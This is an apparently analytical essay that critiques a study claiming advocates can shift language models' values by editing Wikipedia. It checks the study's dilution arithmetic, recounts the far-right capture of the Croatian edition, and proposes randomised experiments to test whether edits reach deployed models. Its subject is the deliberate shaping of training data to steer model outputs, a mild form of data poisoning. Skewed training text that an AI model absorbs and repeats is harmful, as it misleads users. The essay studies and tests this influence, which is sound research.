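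Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that none of the experiments measured what a chatbot says in conversation. Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and the paper discloses that all three researchers work with animal-welfare research organisations. These affiliations don't make the results wrong, but the paper recommends this kind of editing to advocates as a way to influence AI that takes few resources, so an independent replication would be valuable.

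### The dilution estimate

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect survives in much larger models. They assume that a document's influence shrinks in proportion to the total amount of training text, but grows with the extra weight that developers give Wikipedia and with the number of passes over it. Their estimate is

dilution = N / (w × e × N₀)

where N is the large model's training text, N₀ is that of the model in the experiment, w is the extra weight and e the number of passes. With 15 trillion tokens for N, 1 trillion for N₀, and 3 for both w and e, the result is 15 / 9, or about 1.7. They allow for a range of two to five in their conclusion.

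Several of these inputs are doubtful. Meta reports that Llama 3.2 trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, not 1 trillion. The formula also multiplies the large model's exposure to Wikipedia by nine but not Llama's, although Meta may have repeated Wikipedia too. If both models treated Wikipedia alike, the factor of nine would cancel out, and using Meta's figure of 9 trillion tokens, the dilution would by coincidence still be 15 / 9. Nine passes is also more than the three or four the paper mentions, and more than Soofi S made, let alone OLMo-3.

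A more serious problem is that the starting point does not match the experiment. MAGIC measured the influence of the edits during fine-tuning on 236 documents, not during pretraining on a trillion tokens. If the documents averaged 500 tokens, which is an assumption for illustration, the whole training set had 118,000 tokens. Putting that figure in the formula gives

15 trillion / (3 × 3 × 118,000) ≈ 14 million

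The edits made up about half of the text in the experiment, but even with nine passes they would make up only about one part in 28 million of the large model's training text. By the paper's rule, the dilution would therefore be about 14 million-fold instead of 1.7-fold.

The edits may still affect large models, because the rule is too crude to predict their effect. BLOOM could answer some quiz questions with only about ten relevant documents in its training data, a tiny share of the total. An edit could therefore matter for a little-known organisation whose animal-welfare record appears almost nowhere else, but hardly matter for a famous restaurant chain.

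Brazilek and colleagues argue that news reports and press releases containing the same information reinforce the edits. This would make a model more likely to know about a broken promise on caged hens, but it would also make Wikipedia's contribution harder to detect. If the model had already learned about the promise from fifty news reports, removing the Wikipedia section from the training data might change nothing.

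### Organised editing and the Croatian edition

The Croatian Wikipedia is the best-documented case of a group taking over an edition. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) describes how a small group of administrators controlled it from at least 2011 until 2020. They introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and when people objected, they reversed those people's edits or blocked them.

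One example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustase regime during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp", and gave historians' estimates of the number of victims no more weight than the much lower figures of known deniers. Volunteers had removed many of the Croatian edition's administrators by 2020. In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment that called the episode "project capture".

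Kharazian and colleagues interviewed editors to find out why the Croatian edition was captured while the closely related Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions largely escaped. They propose that the Croatian edition was an attractive target, was slow to open its positions of authority to newcomers, and relied more on personal relationships than on formal rules. A shortage of editors alone can't explain the capture, because the Croatian edition has averaged 181 active editors a month since 2016, compared with 44 for the Bosnian one.

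*Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia* reports that the Pro-Animal Wikipedians add accurate, sourced material and follow Wikipedia's rules. Some readers still objected that an encyclopedia should not be a propaganda tool, and pointed to a rule against recruiting people to sway editors' decisions. Others replied that the rule concerns disputes and votes, and that the edits make articles more balanced. A true and well-sourced section can still give a subject more space than Wikipedia's neutrality policy allows.

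A large Wikipedia edition is harder to take over than a small one. In November 2025, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales criticised the English article "Gaza genocide" as not neutral and suggested a different approach. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that editors asked him to argue his case like anyone else, and that one remarked he was "just an editor". Wilmot adds that Wikipedia's role in chatbots' answers has encouraged its political critics, so the incentive to influence its articles is probably growing.

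A developer who downloaded the Croatian edition in 2018 would have received the false account of Jasenovac. Kharazian and colleagues showed how a group can skew the text, but they did not study whether any language model learned from it.

### Linking an edit to a deployed model

To show that an editing campaign changed a deployed model, researchers would first have to show that the model's training data included the edited text. Dates can rule this out. Brazilek and colleagues write that GPT-4 and other leading models have already trained on the pages the group edited. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so its original version cannot have learned from an edit that relies on a 2025 report. If the training corpus is open, anyone can search it for the edited sentences, including copies on other websites.

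Researchers would then need to know what the model would have said without the edits. They could take an open model such as OLMo-3 and repeat a late stage of its training several times, using the edited articles in some runs and the previous versions in others, with Wikipedia at its usual weight. The Croatian edition would suit this experiment because its articles from before and after 2020 differ sharply. They should test the resulting models in ordinary conversations, for example by asking what happened at Jasenovac, or asking for a description of a supermarket without mentioning animals.

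Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude, but a campaign could produce good evidence by choosing at random which articles to edit. Suppose volunteers listed 200 articles that lacked a well-sourced section on animal welfare and added one to a random half. Researchers could question a model from before the edits and a later one about all 200 subjects, with web search off so that neither could look up the articles. News coverage would affect both halves about equally, so if the later model brought up animal welfare more often only for the edited half, the edits would be the likely cause.
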